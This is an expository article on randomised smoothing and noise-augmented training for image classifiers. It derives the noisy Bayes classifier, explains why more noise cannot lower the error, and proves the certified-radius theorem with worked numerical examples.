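# Bayes-optimal classifiers for randomised smoothing and noise-augmented training

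## What are randomised smoothing and noise-augmented training?

Randomised smoothing is a method for making a classifier's answers provably stable. The user makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. A theorem then gives a distance within which no alteration of the image can change that answer. Noise-augmented training is the older practice of adding random noise to a network's training examples while leaving their labels unchanged. Smoothing works poorly without it, because a network trained only on clean images usually misclassifies the noisy copies. Both techniques apply to any input made of numbers, though nearly all the experiments use images.

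### Classifiers, posteriors and the Bayes error

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. An image input is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Theorists treat inputs and their correct labels as random draws from a data distribution, which determines how often each input occurs and how often each label goes with it. The same input can have different correct labels. For example, two people can make the same mark on paper, one meaning a 1 and the other a 7, and no rule can classify both correctly. The posterior is the probability of each class given the input.

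Suppose a machine sorts handwritten ones and sevens, and all it measures is the stroke at the top of the digit. Out of 100 digits, the counts are these:

| Top stroke | Ones | Sevens | Posterior of "one" | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 36 | 4 | 0.9 | one |
| short | 12 | 18 | 0.4 | seven |
| long | 3 | 27 | 0.1 | seven |

The Bayes classifier picks the class with the highest posterior at every input. Here it errs on 4 + 12 + 3 = 19 digits in 100, so the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach on this problem, is 19%. Answering "one" for short strokes would raise the error rate to 25%. More data or a bigger network would not bring it below 19%, because the data distribution and what the machine measures determine that limit. A noisy sensor that sometimes registered a short stroke as a long one would change the posteriors and might change the best answers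 too.

Nobody knows the data distribution for photographs, so nobody can write down the Bayes classifier. A trained network at best approximates it.

### Adversarial examples, and what counts as safety from them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier changes its answer. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gives a standard illustration, in which a small sticker on a stop sign leads a self-driving car to recognise it as a yield sign.

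"Slightly" needs a measure. Write the alteration as a list of changes δ₁, …, δ_d, one for each of the d numbers in the input. Its ℓ2 norm is √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), the ordinary straight-line length. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, ignoring sign. A limit on the ℓ2 norm lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. A limit on the ℓ∞ norm lets the attacker touch every pixel, but none by more than the limit. For a sense of scale, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness steps, or 100 pixels by 25 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8. (They scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so 255 steps is the whole range.)

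The two norms can differ more when inputs contain more numbers. If the attacker shifts all d numbers by the same amount t, the ℓ∞ norm of the change is t but its ℓ2 norm is t√d. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers each, so a hardly visible shift of 8 brightness steps everywhere has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. Gaussian noise leads to guarantees in the ℓ2 norm, and an ℓ2 guarantee of 0.5 does not cover that shift.

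The obvious way to test whether a classifier is robust is to attack it, but a failed attack shows only that this attack, run for this long, found nothing. Cohen and colleagues list several defences that appeared robust against the attacks of the time but that stronger attacks later broke. A certificate proves that, for a particular input, no alteration within a stated distance, called the certified radius, changes the prediction. This covers every attack within that distance, including those nobody has invented yet.

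Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Correctness is required because a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly stable but mostly wrong. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under the worst attack of size r. Suppose a classifier labels 90 out of 100 test images correctly, an attack of size r flips 30 of those 90, and 45 of the 90 are certified at radius r. Then the true accuracy under the worst attack of that size is between 45% and 60%. A better attack or a better proof can narrow this range. An input without a certificate is not necessarily vulnerable, since the method of proof may be too weak to cover it.

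### The two procedures

The first step is to train a network, called the base classifier, on noisy inputs. The engineer chooses a noise level σ, the standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate. For every batch of training examples, the training program draws fresh Gaussian noise, adds it to the inputs, keeps the labels, and updates the network on the result. *REaaS* (2023) describes the procedure this way. Because the noise is new each time, an image used fifty times in training appears as fifty different noisy pictures of, say, the same frog, all labelled "frog".

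At test time the smoothed classifier takes over. Its definition is short. If f is the base classifier and ε is Gaussian noise at level σ, the smoothed classifier g returns for an input x the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c). Nobody can calculate that probability exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, and their certification routine runs like this:

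1. Make a small number of noisy copies of the input (100 in most of their experiments), run them through the base classifier and note the most frequent class.
2. Make a much larger number of fresh noisy copies (100,000) and count how many of them the base classifier puts in that class. The copies have to be fresh, because a count on the copies that picked the winner would tend to overstate its share.
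3. From the count, compute a lower bound on the true probability of the class that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class together with a certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

If 93,000 of the 100,000 copies come out as "frog", the lower bound is a little under 93%. At σ = 0.25, the theorem of Cohen and colleagues converts that bound into an ℓ2 radius of about 0.36. Roughly, such a theorem is possible because two nearby inputs have overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so the votes on them cannot differ too much.

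The base classifier's answer on the original image does not affect the result, so the smoothed classifier would still return "frog" even if that answer were "toad". The theorem also requires nothing of the base classifier's design, so the method can handle networks of any size. However, certification takes a lot of computation. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a graphics card. A prediction without a radius took them 0.15 seconds, since 100 copies are often enough. According to Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, a tight bound still usually requires 10,000 to 100,000 passes through the network per input.

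Adding more noise lets the smoothed classifier certify predictions at larger radii but lowers its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues report that with σ = 0.25 the classifier was right on 77% of test images but could certify none of them at radius 1.0. With σ = 1.00 it was right on only 47% but could certify 22% of all test images at that radius.

Training and prediction also use noise differently. Lecuyer and colleagues note that, in their version, the network is trained to label an image correctly under a single draw of noise, while the prediction combines many draws. Training for accuracy on single noisy images is not quite the same as training for a large certified radius on many inputs.

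### Why a network trained on clean images votes badly

The guarantee also applies to a network trained only on clean images, but its votes on noisy copies of an image are wrong or too scattered for any class to get a majority.

Geometry explains much of why a network trained only on clean images may misclassify noisy ones. Gaussian noise at level σ on d coordinates almost always has a length close to σ√d. For a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.25, that is about 13.9, while the certified radii at this noise level stay below 1. Practically all the noisy copies used in the vote therefore lie many times farther from the original than any alteration the vote protects against. Cohen and colleagues conclude that at moderate noise levels, clean and noisy images occupy almost entirely separate regions of the input space. Training on clean images does not constrain the network's answers in the noisy region,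 so there is no reason to expect them to be right.

In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured how much certified accuracy is lost without noise training. They compared a 110-layer network trained ordinarily on CIFAR-10 with one trained on noisy images, as Cohen and colleagues had done. They also tested the ordinarily trained network, unchanged, with a denoiser in front of it, a second network that removes the noise before classification. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

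| Base classifier | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with noise | 59 | 45 | 31 | 21 |
| Trained on clean images | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on clean images, behind a denoiser | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 |

In the 0.25 column, the smoothed version of the clean-trained network classified only 10% of unattacked test images correctly, no better than guessing among ten classes, compared with 77% for the noise-trained network. The gap was similar on ImageNet at radius 0.5, with 4% for the clean-trained network and 52% for the noise-trained one. Lecuyer and colleagues had already found that removing the noise from training left almost no certified accuracy, and Lin and colleagues still count the dependence on noise-augmented training among the main practical drawbacks of smoothing.

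The third row of the table indicates that the clean-trained network had learned to recognise the ten classes but couldn't cope with noise. This result still depended on training with noise, because the base classifier includes the denoiser, which Salman and colleagues trained on noisy images. For their best CIFAR-10 results, they trained the denoiser so that the network would make the same prediction on the denoised image as on the clean one.

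### Where the two ideas came from

Engineers added noise to training data long before they used it to defend against attackers. According to *Lateral Connections in Denoising Autoencoders Support Supervised Learning*, Sietsma and Dow proposed it in 1991 as a form of regularisation, which means any method that keeps a network from fitting chance features of its training sample. At about the same time, Koistinen and Holmstrom, in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, tested it on an artificial problem with two Gaussian classes in four dimensions. They knew that the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on this problem, was 11.6%. With 176 training examples, a small network had an error rate of 21.0% when trained without noise and 14.5% with it, so adding noise closed about two thirds of the gap to the Bayes error. They chose the amount of noise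 by applying a statistical procedure to the training data and warned against choosing it blindly.

In those years, researchers added noise during training to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Effects of Training with Noisy Inputs*, attribute the benefit to noise blurring the data. *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* gives a related mathematical result, that input noise favours networks whose output varies smoothly with the input. Smoothness seems similar to robustness, and some researchers later proposed Gaussian training noise as a defence in its own right. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, report that subsequent work found it ineffective.

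In 2018, researchers began to use noise at test time as well as in training, and to prove that the resulting classifier was robust. Lecuyer and colleagues based their proof on differential privacy, a theory about how much the output of a randomised computation can reveal about any one entry in a database. They treated the pixels as the entries, averaged the network's scores over many draws of noise, and obtained the first certified defence to work on networks of ImageNet size. Li and colleagues proved larger radii from the same votes by using the Rényi divergence, a measure of distance between probability distributions. They also changed the training, adding a penalty on networks whose outputs differ between noisy and clean versions of an image. Cohen and colleagues then found the largest ℓ2 radius that anyone can prove from the vote probabilities alone, named the technique randomised smoothing,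 and certified 49% of their ImageNet test images at radius 0.5.

That settled how to compute a radius from a vote, but not what sort of base classifier to use. Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, observe that nearly everyone trains on noise, though its precise effect on the smoothed classifier remains unclear. One way to study this effect is to consider ideal training. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, noise-augmented training would produce the Bayes classifier for noisy inputs, the rule that makes the fewest errors on images with Gaussian noise at level σ. Its definition doesn't involve an attacker. What does this ideal classifier look like, and how robust would it be with and without the vote?

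## What is the best classifier that noise-augmented training can reach?

Adding noise to the training inputs changes the problem the network is learning to solve, and the new problem has its own Bayes classifier. The earlier digit sorter, which measures only the top stroke, answers "seven" for a short stroke because 18 of the 30 digits with a short stroke are sevens. Now suppose a faulty sensor reports a short stroke for half of the 40 digits with no top stroke, misreading 18 ones and 2 sevens. A reading of "short" now covers 30 ones and 20 sevens, so the best answer is now "one", and the lowest possible error rate rises from 19% to 25%.

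A sorter trained on these readings with the correct labels would learn the new answer. It would then be wrong about most digits that really have a short stroke, but it only gets readings, and given the reading, "one" is more likely to be correct. Gaussian noise on images can also change the best answers and raise the unavoidable error, with integrals in place of counts.

### What the training loss rewards

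A noisy input z = x + ε is a clean input x plus noise ε. At each training step, the network receives random pairs (z, label) drawn from the noisy distribution, which is the data distribution convolved with the noise density. Convolution replaces each point with a small cloud of noise centred on it and adds up the clouds. With unlimited data, the average training loss approaches the expected loss on this distribution.

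Most classifier networks output a probability for each class, and engineers usually train them with the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Fix one noisy input z and suppose that, whenever it occurs, the label is "frog" with probability 0.75 and "toad" otherwise. A network that outputs h for "frog" has an expected loss of

−0.75 log h − 0.25 log(1 − h).

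With natural logarithms, that comes to 0.65 for an overconfident h = 0.9, 0.61 for a timid h = 0.6, and 0.56 for h = 0.75. Setting the derivative to zero confirms that 0.75 is the minimum. For any number of classes, with true probabilities η_k and outputs h_k, the expected loss splits into two parts:

−Σ η_k log h_k = −Σ η_k log η_k + Σ η_k log(η_k / h_k).

The network's output does not affect the part that contains only η. The other part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when every h_k equals η_k. The log loss at z is therefore lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities. A network flexible enough to set its output at each z separately can reach this minimum at every z, and its outputs are then the noisy posterior. Picking the class with the highest output gives the noisy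 Bayes classifier.

A small network has to compromise between inputs, and the compromise with the lowest log loss need not be the one with the fewest errors. Pal and Sulam avoid this problem in their analysis by assuming that the network is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to learn the true probabilities. The same assumption holds for the rest of this derivation.

### The noisy posterior as a ratio and as an average

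Let π_k be the share of class k in the data (its prior), p_k the density of its clean inputs and φ_σ the density of the noise. A member of class k ends up at z if it started at some x and the noise happened to equal z − x. Adding up over all starting points gives the density of the class's noisy inputs,

q_k(z) = ∫ p_k(x) φ_σ(z − x) dx,

which is a blurred copy of p_k. Bayes' rule then gives the noisy posterior:

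P(class k | z) = π_k q_k(z) / q(z), where q(z) = Σ_j π_j q_j(z).

So the noisy posterior is the prior times the convolved class density, divided by the convolved density of all the data.

In principle, an engineer could use this ratio directly, without training a classifier on noisy images. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) describes an approximate version. A diffusion model is a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps, and it also gives a lower bound on the log density of an image. Computing this bound once for each class turns the model into a classifier. Earlier classifiers of this kind could handle only clean images, so they were unsuitable as base classifiers for smoothing. The paper therefore derives a corresponding bound for noisy images.

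The ratio can also be rewritten in terms of the clean posterior. Let p(x) be the density of all clean inputs together and η_k(x) = π_k p_k(x) / p(x) the posterior of class k at the clean input x. Substituting η_k(x) p(x) for π_k p_k(x) in the formula gives

P(class k | z) = ∫ η_k(x) w(x | z) dx, where w(x | z) = p(x) φ_σ(z − x) / q(z).

The weight w(x | z) is the probability density of the clean input x given the noisy input z. The noisy posterior is the average of the clean posterior over all the clean inputs that could have produced z, weighted by w(x | z). The weight is large when x is common and the noise is likely to turn it into z. The same rule applies to the faulty sensor. Its 50 readings of "short" come from 30 digits with a real short stroke, where the posterior of "one" is 0.4, and 20 with no stroke, where it is 0.9. The average is (30 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.9) / 50 = 0.6, which matches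 the count of 30 ones in 50.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, also arrive at this average, but by modelling an attacker as a random process that turns a clean input into the one the classifier receives. They predict the label by averaging over the clean inputs that could have produced the received input. To make this computable, they use the training examples in place of the data distribution and weight each example by the probability that the process would turn it into the received input. Gaussian noise is the simplest process they consider.

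### Why more noise cannot lower the error

The noisy Bayes error β_σ is the error rate of the noisy Bayes classifier on noisy inputs. Intuitively, β_σ should not fall as σ grows, and a short proof confirms this for Gaussian noise.

When σ₁ < σ₂, adding independent Gaussian noise at level √(σ₂² − σ₁²) to an image with noise at level σ₁ gives an image with noise at level σ₂, because the variances add. So one way to classify images at level σ₁ is to add this extra noise and apply the Bayes classifier for σ₂, which gives an error rate of β_σ₂. The Bayes classifier for σ₁ does at least as well as any other method at that level, so β_σ₁ is at most β_σ₂.

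In symbols, the accuracy of the noisy Bayes classifier is ∫ max_k π_k q_k(z) dz, the area under the upper edge of the class curves. Extra noise blurs every curve. Each curve lies on or below the upper edge, so each blurred curve lies on or below the blurred upper edge. Blurring does not change the area under a curve, so the new upper edge has no more area under it than the old one. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, use this argument to prove that convolving a data distribution with any density cannot lower its Bayes error. Their printed proof omits the class priors, but the same proof works with them included. They also estimated the densities behind several data sets, including CIFAR-10, and found a higher Bayes error after convolution in every case.

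Their theorem compares noise with no noise. It can compare two amounts of noise only when the larger equals the smaller plus something independent, which is true of Gaussian noise but not of every kind. Zhang and Sun mostly work with uniform noise over a region around the input. For this noise, the Bayes error does not always grow with the size of the region, although they state that it does. Suppose the labels 0 and 1 alternate along a very long line, in stripes one unit wide. With uniform noise on ±1, a noisy input could have come from anywhere in a window two units wide, which always contains equal amounts of both labels, so the best classifier errs half the time. If the noise widens to ±1.5, the window is three units wide and nearly always contains more of one label than the other, so the best classifier errs on only about 42% of noisy inputs.

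With Gaussian noise this can't happen, and in simple cases there is a formula for the rise. If the data consist of two equally common images a distance D apart, each with its own label, the noisy Bayes classifier picks the nearer one. Only the part of the noise along the line between the two images matters, and its standard deviation is σ however many pixels there are. It causes an error when it exceeds D/2 towards the other image, so β_σ = Φ(−D / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. For D = 1 this gives 2.3% at σ = 0.25, 16% at σ = 0.5 and 31% at σ = 1. This also explains why a CIFAR-10 image can still be classified after noise of length 13.9 is added, because nearly all of that length lies in directions irrelevant to telling two images apart.

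As σ grows without limit, the blurred classes become indistinguishable, and the best strategy is to always predict the most common class. With ten equally common classes, β_σ approaches 90%.

### Why the noisy posterior is not the clean posterior plus blur

There is a simpler formula that looks right, and it appears in the literature. It convolves the clean posterior itself with the noise:

∫ η_k(x) φ_σ(z − x) dx.

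Unlike the correct average, this plain convolution leaves the data density p(x) out of its weights, so a rare clean input counts as much as a common one at the same distance from z. Pal and Sulam derive the convolution in an appendix. They correctly split the probability of the label according to the value of the noise, but then they weight each value by its overall density instead of its density given the noisy input. They justify this by the independence of the noise from the data. The noise is independent of the clean input, but not of the noisy input, which is the sum of the two.

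A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Clean inputs lie between 0 and 1. Their density is 1.8 below 0.5, where the label is always 0, and 0.2 from 0.5 upwards, where the label is always 1. So 90% of inputs have label 0, and a boundary at 0.5 classifies every clean input correctly. The noise is uniform on ±0.1.

Suppose the noisy input is 0.55, so the clean input was between 0.45 and 0.65. Three quarters of that interval lies above 0.5, so plain convolution gives label 1 a probability of 0.75. But inputs are nine times as dense below 0.5 as above it. The stretch from 0.45 to 0.5 holds 1.8 × 0.05 = 9% of the data, while the stretch from 0.5 to 0.65 holds only 0.2 × 0.15 = 3%. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 3 / (9 + 3) = 0.25, and the best answer is label 0. Given a noisy input of 0.55, the noise also averages +0.05 rather than zero, because the clean input probably came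 from the denser region below 0.5.

The two labels are equally likely where 1.8 × (0.6 − z) = 0.2 × (z − 0.4), which gives z = 0.58. Plain convolution would leave the boundary at 0.5. On noisy inputs, a boundary at 0.5 gives an error rate of 5.0% and a boundary at 0.58 gives 1.8%, so a network trained to the optimum would learn the boundary at 0.58.

Because of that shift, the noisy Bayes classifier gives the wrong label to every clean input between 0.5 and 0.58. These make up only 1.6% of all inputs, but they all have label 1, the rarer class, and make up 16% of it. The shift also makes the classifier more robust, because it moves the boundary to where there is little data. If an attacker can move any input by up to 0.05, the classifier with its boundary at 0.5 stays correct on 90% of inputs, and the one with its boundary at 0.58 on 97.4%. Plain convolution doesn't capture either the errors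 on clean inputs or the gain in robustness.

Plain convolution is correct under what statisticians call Berkson error, where the true value varies around the observed value and the variation is independent of the observed value. Wang (2004), in *Estimation of nonlinear models with Berkson measurement errors*, gives the example of an epidemiologist who knows the air pollution at a measuring station but not what each resident breathes in. To predict a resident's health from the station's value, the epidemiologist should average over the variation in exposure with its plain density, which is a convolution. In the classical model, an instrument instead adds an error to the true value, so the error is independent of the true value but depends on the reading. Noise-augmented training belongs to the classical model because it adds noise to clean images. *Bayesian analysis of measurement error models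 using INLA* (2013) points out that observed values vary more than true ones under classical error and less under Berkson error. Noisy images vary more than clean ones, which confirms that the error is classical.

Plain convolution agrees with the noisy posterior at z when the data density is constant across all the clean inputs from which the noise could plausibly have reached z, because the density then cancels out of the weights. In a supplement, Arce and colleagues derive randomised smoothing as a special case of their framework by assuming a uniform density of clean inputs and Gaussian noise, which turns the average over possible origins into a plain convolution. Their derivation is valid under the uniform density they list as an assumption, whereas Pal and Sulam claim the formula for data in general.

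The derivation by Arce and colleagues also helps show how plain convolution differs from the noisy posterior. Convolution adds noise to the given input and averages the clean classifier's probabilities over the results, which is a soft version of the smoothing vote. The noisy posterior works in the opposite direction, from the noisy input back to the clean inputs that may have produced it.

For photographs the two differ greatly. A CIFAR-10 image with noise at σ = 0.25 lies about 13.9 from its original. Plain convolution averages the clean posterior over points with noise added twice, which lie about 19.6 from the original. Practically none of these points is an image that would occur in the clean data, so the data do not determine a clean posterior there. The correct average gives such points no weight. Pal and Sulam's theorems on when noise training helps concern a classifier built from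 the plain convolution. Because the density of photographs is far from flat, the error affects how far those theorems describe a trained network.

### What noise does to a small but reliable clue

In the one-dimensional example, noise moved the boundary. With two or more features, noise can also rotate the boundary and so change which features the classifier relies on. Suppose two equally common classes have Gaussian inputs with means (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1). In both classes, the two features are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.05.

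Feature 1 differs a lot between the classes but also varies a lot within them. A classifier that used only feature 1 would be right 84.1% of the time. Feature 2 differs very little between the classes, but it varies so little within each class that a classifier using it alone would be right 97.7% of the time.

Gaussian noise at level σ adds σ² to the variance of each feature and leaves the means alone, so the noisy classes are Gaussian too. The logarithm of the ratio of their densities at z is 2(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂), where each weight is

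w_i = μ_i / (s_i² + σ²),

with μ_i the mean of the feature in the positive class and s_i its standard deviation. The Bayes classifier picks the positive class when w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ is above zero. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives the same rule in matrix form for two Gaussian classes with opposite means.

Without noise, the weights are 1 / 1 = 1 for feature 1 and 0.1 / 0.0025 = 40 for feature 2. The classifier relies heavily on feature 2 and is right on 98.7% of inputs, but it is very easy to attack. An input at the positive mean scores 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. Although the class means are about 2 apart, lowering feature 2 by only 0.125, from 0.1 to −0.025, brings the score to zero, and lowering it further flips the answer.

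At σ = 0.5 the weights are 1 / 1.25 = 0.8 and 0.1 / 0.2525 = 0.396. The noise is ten times as large as the natural variation in feature 2, so that feature alone would classify only 57.9% of noisy inputs correctly. Feature 1 alone would classify 81.4% correctly, only slightly fewer than without noise. The noisy Bayes classifier therefore relies mainly on feature 1, and the same attack on the positive mean barely changes this classifier's score.

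Because this classifier is linear, the distance from an input to the boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by √(w₁² + w₂²), and no smaller change to the input can alter the answer. We can therefore calculate exactly how accuracy and robustness change with the noise level. The right-hand column of the table gives the share of clean inputs that are classified correctly and are at least 0.25 from the boundary.

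| σ | w₂ / w₁ | β_σ (error on noisy inputs) | Accuracy on clean inputs | Distance from class mean to boundary | Correct and at least 0.25 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0.125 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 9.0% | 95.3% | 0.22 | 42% |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 14.8% | 87.7% | 0.61 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 18.0% | 85.3% | 0.94 | 78% |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 23.8% | 84.6% | 1.00 | 78% |

At σ = 0.5, clean accuracy has fallen by about 13 percentage points, and the share of inputs that are safe from an attack of size 0.25 has risen from about 1% to 78%, although the training involved no attacker. The noise made one feature useless, so the classifier stopped relying on it, and an attacker could also have overwhelmed that feature with a small change. Most of the gain in safety is already present at σ = 0.25. Doubling σ from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers accuracy a little more and does not increase the share of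 inputs that are safe from an attack of size 0.25.

The table also shows that at σ = 0.5 the classifier errs on 18.0% of noisy inputs but only 14.7% of clean ones. β_σ is the lowest possible error on noisy inputs. It doesn't directly give the same classifier's error on clean images, or the error of a vote over its answers.

The robustness gained from noise training depends on the data. This example is unusually favourable because the most reliable feature is also the one an attacker can overwhelm with the smallest perturbation. If both features had the same standard deviation, σ² would shrink both weights by the same factor. Noise training would then leave the ideal classifier's boundary unchanged at every noise level, although β_σ would still rise.

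In the Gaussian example, the robustness comes entirely from the base classifier. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a two-class linear classifier leaves it unchanged, and that the certified radius equals the exact distance to the boundary. The right-hand column is therefore also the certified accuracy at radius 0.25, assuming exact vote probabilities. Neural networks have curved boundaries, so a vote can change their predictions.

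## Why does a majority vote under noise come with a guarantee?

For the linear classifier in the last example, we can calculate the distance to the boundary from two weights. We cannot do this for a large neural network, but counting its votes on noisy copies of an image is enough to show that the majority answer stays the same for nearby images. An attack shifts the noisy copies, and the theorem limits how many votes the majority answer can lose as a result.

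### The theorem

Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning class on a noisy copy of the image x, and p_B the highest probability of any other class. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier returns the same class at every point closer to x, in the ℓ2 norm, than

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution function Φ. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A, and since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula shortens to

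R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

An 84% majority therefore gives a radius of about σ, and a 97.7% majority about 2σ. The radius grows faster as the vote share approaches 100%. Raising the share from 50% to 60% adds 0.25σ, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.76σ.

The short formula also works with many classes if all the other classes are treated as one, but the radius may be smaller than necessary. Suppose "frog" gets 60% of the votes at σ = 0.5 and four other classes get 10% each. The full formula gives a radius of 0.38, and the short one gives only 0.13. Cohen and colleagues use the short one anyway because they found that the votes that don't go to the top class usually go to a single runner-up.

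### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

The proof for two classes starts from a fixed alteration δ of length |δ|. Noisy copies of the original image form a Gaussian cloud around x, and noisy copies of the altered image form an identical cloud around x + δ. Let S be the region of input space where the base classifier answers "frog". We know from the vote on x only that S contains a share p_A of the original cloud. The next step is to find the smallest share of the altered cloud that S could contain given that constraint.

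At any point z, the density of the altered cloud divided by the density of the original cloud is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − |δ|²/(2σ²) ),

where δ·(z − x) is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. Moving z sideways does not change it.

A region that contains p_A of the original cloud and as little as possible of the altered one should consist of the points with the lowest ratios. These points form a half-space H behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For H to contain exactly p_A of the original cloud, its boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x in the direction of the attack.

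The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, shows that no region with the same share of the original cloud as H contains less of the altered cloud. Let S be any other region with that share, and let t be the density ratio on the boundary of H. S leaves out some part of H and includes some part outside H, and the two parts contain equal shares of the original cloud. The ratio is at most t in the omitted part and at least t in the added part, so the added part contains at least as much of the altered cloud as the omitted part does. S therefore contains at least as much of the altered cloud as H.

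What remains is a calculation in one dimension. Along the direction of the attack, the altered cloud is Gaussian with mean |δ| and standard deviation σ, and H contains everything below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Its share of the altered cloud is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ ),

which is above one half exactly when |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other region with the same p_A keeps at least this share, so "frog" still wins.

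For example, if p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the boundary of H is 1.16 from the image. An attack of length 0.5 can reduce the vote for "frog" to no less than 91%, and an attack of length 1.0 to no less than 63%. An attack must have length at least 1.16 to reduce the vote to 50%.

With more classes, the attacker needs one rival to overtake the winner. The same lemma, applied in the other direction, limits the rival's share to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + |δ|/σ). On the scale of standard deviations, the winner falls and the rival rises by at most |δ|/σ each, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2|δ|/σ, which is why the full formula contains σ/2.

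### When the true radius is larger

Cohen and colleagues also show that their radius is tight. For any alteration longer than R, some base classifier with exactly the given vote shares changes its majority answer. In the two-class case, that classifier is the half-space from the proof. No one can therefore prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone, even for selected directions of attack.

The certified radius is exact for a two-class linear classifier because each class region is a half-space. If x is a distance D from the boundary, a noisy copy of x stays on the correct side with probability Φ(D/σ), so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(Φ(D/σ)) = D at every noise level.

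The true radius can be larger than the certified radius when the boundary is curved or broken. Suppose that at σ = 0.5 the base classifier answers "frog" only between two parallel walls, with x halfway between them, and that "frog" again gets 99% of the votes. Each wall must then be 1.29 from x, and an attacker has to move the image about that far to change the majority. The vote share is the same as for the single flat boundary, so the certified radius is still only 1.16.

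Cohen and colleagues construct a case where the difference between the certified radius and the true one is infinite. Inputs are points on a line, σ is 1, and the base classifier outputs "toad" between −0.613 and 0.613 and "frog" everywhere else. At the point 0, "frog" gets 54% of the votes, which certifies a radius of 0.1. But "toad" gets its largest share of the votes at 0, so "frog" wins at every point on the line and no attack can change the result.

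In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) study how much certificates lose in this way. They compare the usual certificate with a perfect one, which would use full knowledge of the base classifier. For noise spread evenly over a ball and cone-shaped decision regions, they prove that the loss grows as the cone gets sharper, and that in high dimensions the usual certificate may guarantee almost no votes after an attack that would really remove almost none. They also tested three networks trained with uniform noise on CIFAR-10. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, the vote share rose when they widened the noise slightly, which cannot happen where the usual certificate is already the best possible. This experiment shows how often the certificate could be improved, but not by how much.

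They query the base classifier under several kinds of noise. Fewer classifiers are consistent with all the resulting measurements than with just one, so the worst case among them is less severe and the certified radius can grow. The vote stays the same, so accuracy does not fall. With enough kinds of noise, the certificate comes as close to the perfect one as desired, but for an arbitrary decision boundary, the number of kinds their proof requires grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

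### The guarantee as a limit on slope

The theorem has an equivalent form that limits how fast the vote can change. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, convert a class's vote share p(x) at each image x to standard deviations, Φ⁻¹(p(x)). This quantity changes by at most 1 per unit of distance when σ = 1, and by at most 1/σ in general. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) proves the limit directly for every σ. A function with such a limit is called Lipschitz, and the limit is its Lipschitz constant.

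The winner's score starts at Φ⁻¹(p_A) and the runner-up's at Φ⁻¹(p_B). An attack of length |δ| can move each score by at most |δ|/σ, so the two cannot meet before |δ| reaches the radius R. The proof of the limit on each score's movement uses the same worst case as before. Among all base classifiers with a given vote share, one with a flat boundary loses votes fastest when the image moves a very small distance.

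Without the conversion, a slope limit gives a much weaker guarantee. The vote share can change by at most 1/(σ√(2π)) per unit of distance, or about 0.8 at σ = 0.5. (Salman and colleagues give a constant twice as large, which is valid but loose.) At that rate, the share would fall from 99% to 50% over a distance of 0.61. The true minimum distance is 1.16, because the share can fall at the full rate only when it is near 50%. At 99%, it can fall only about a fifteenth as fast, and the conversion accounts for this.

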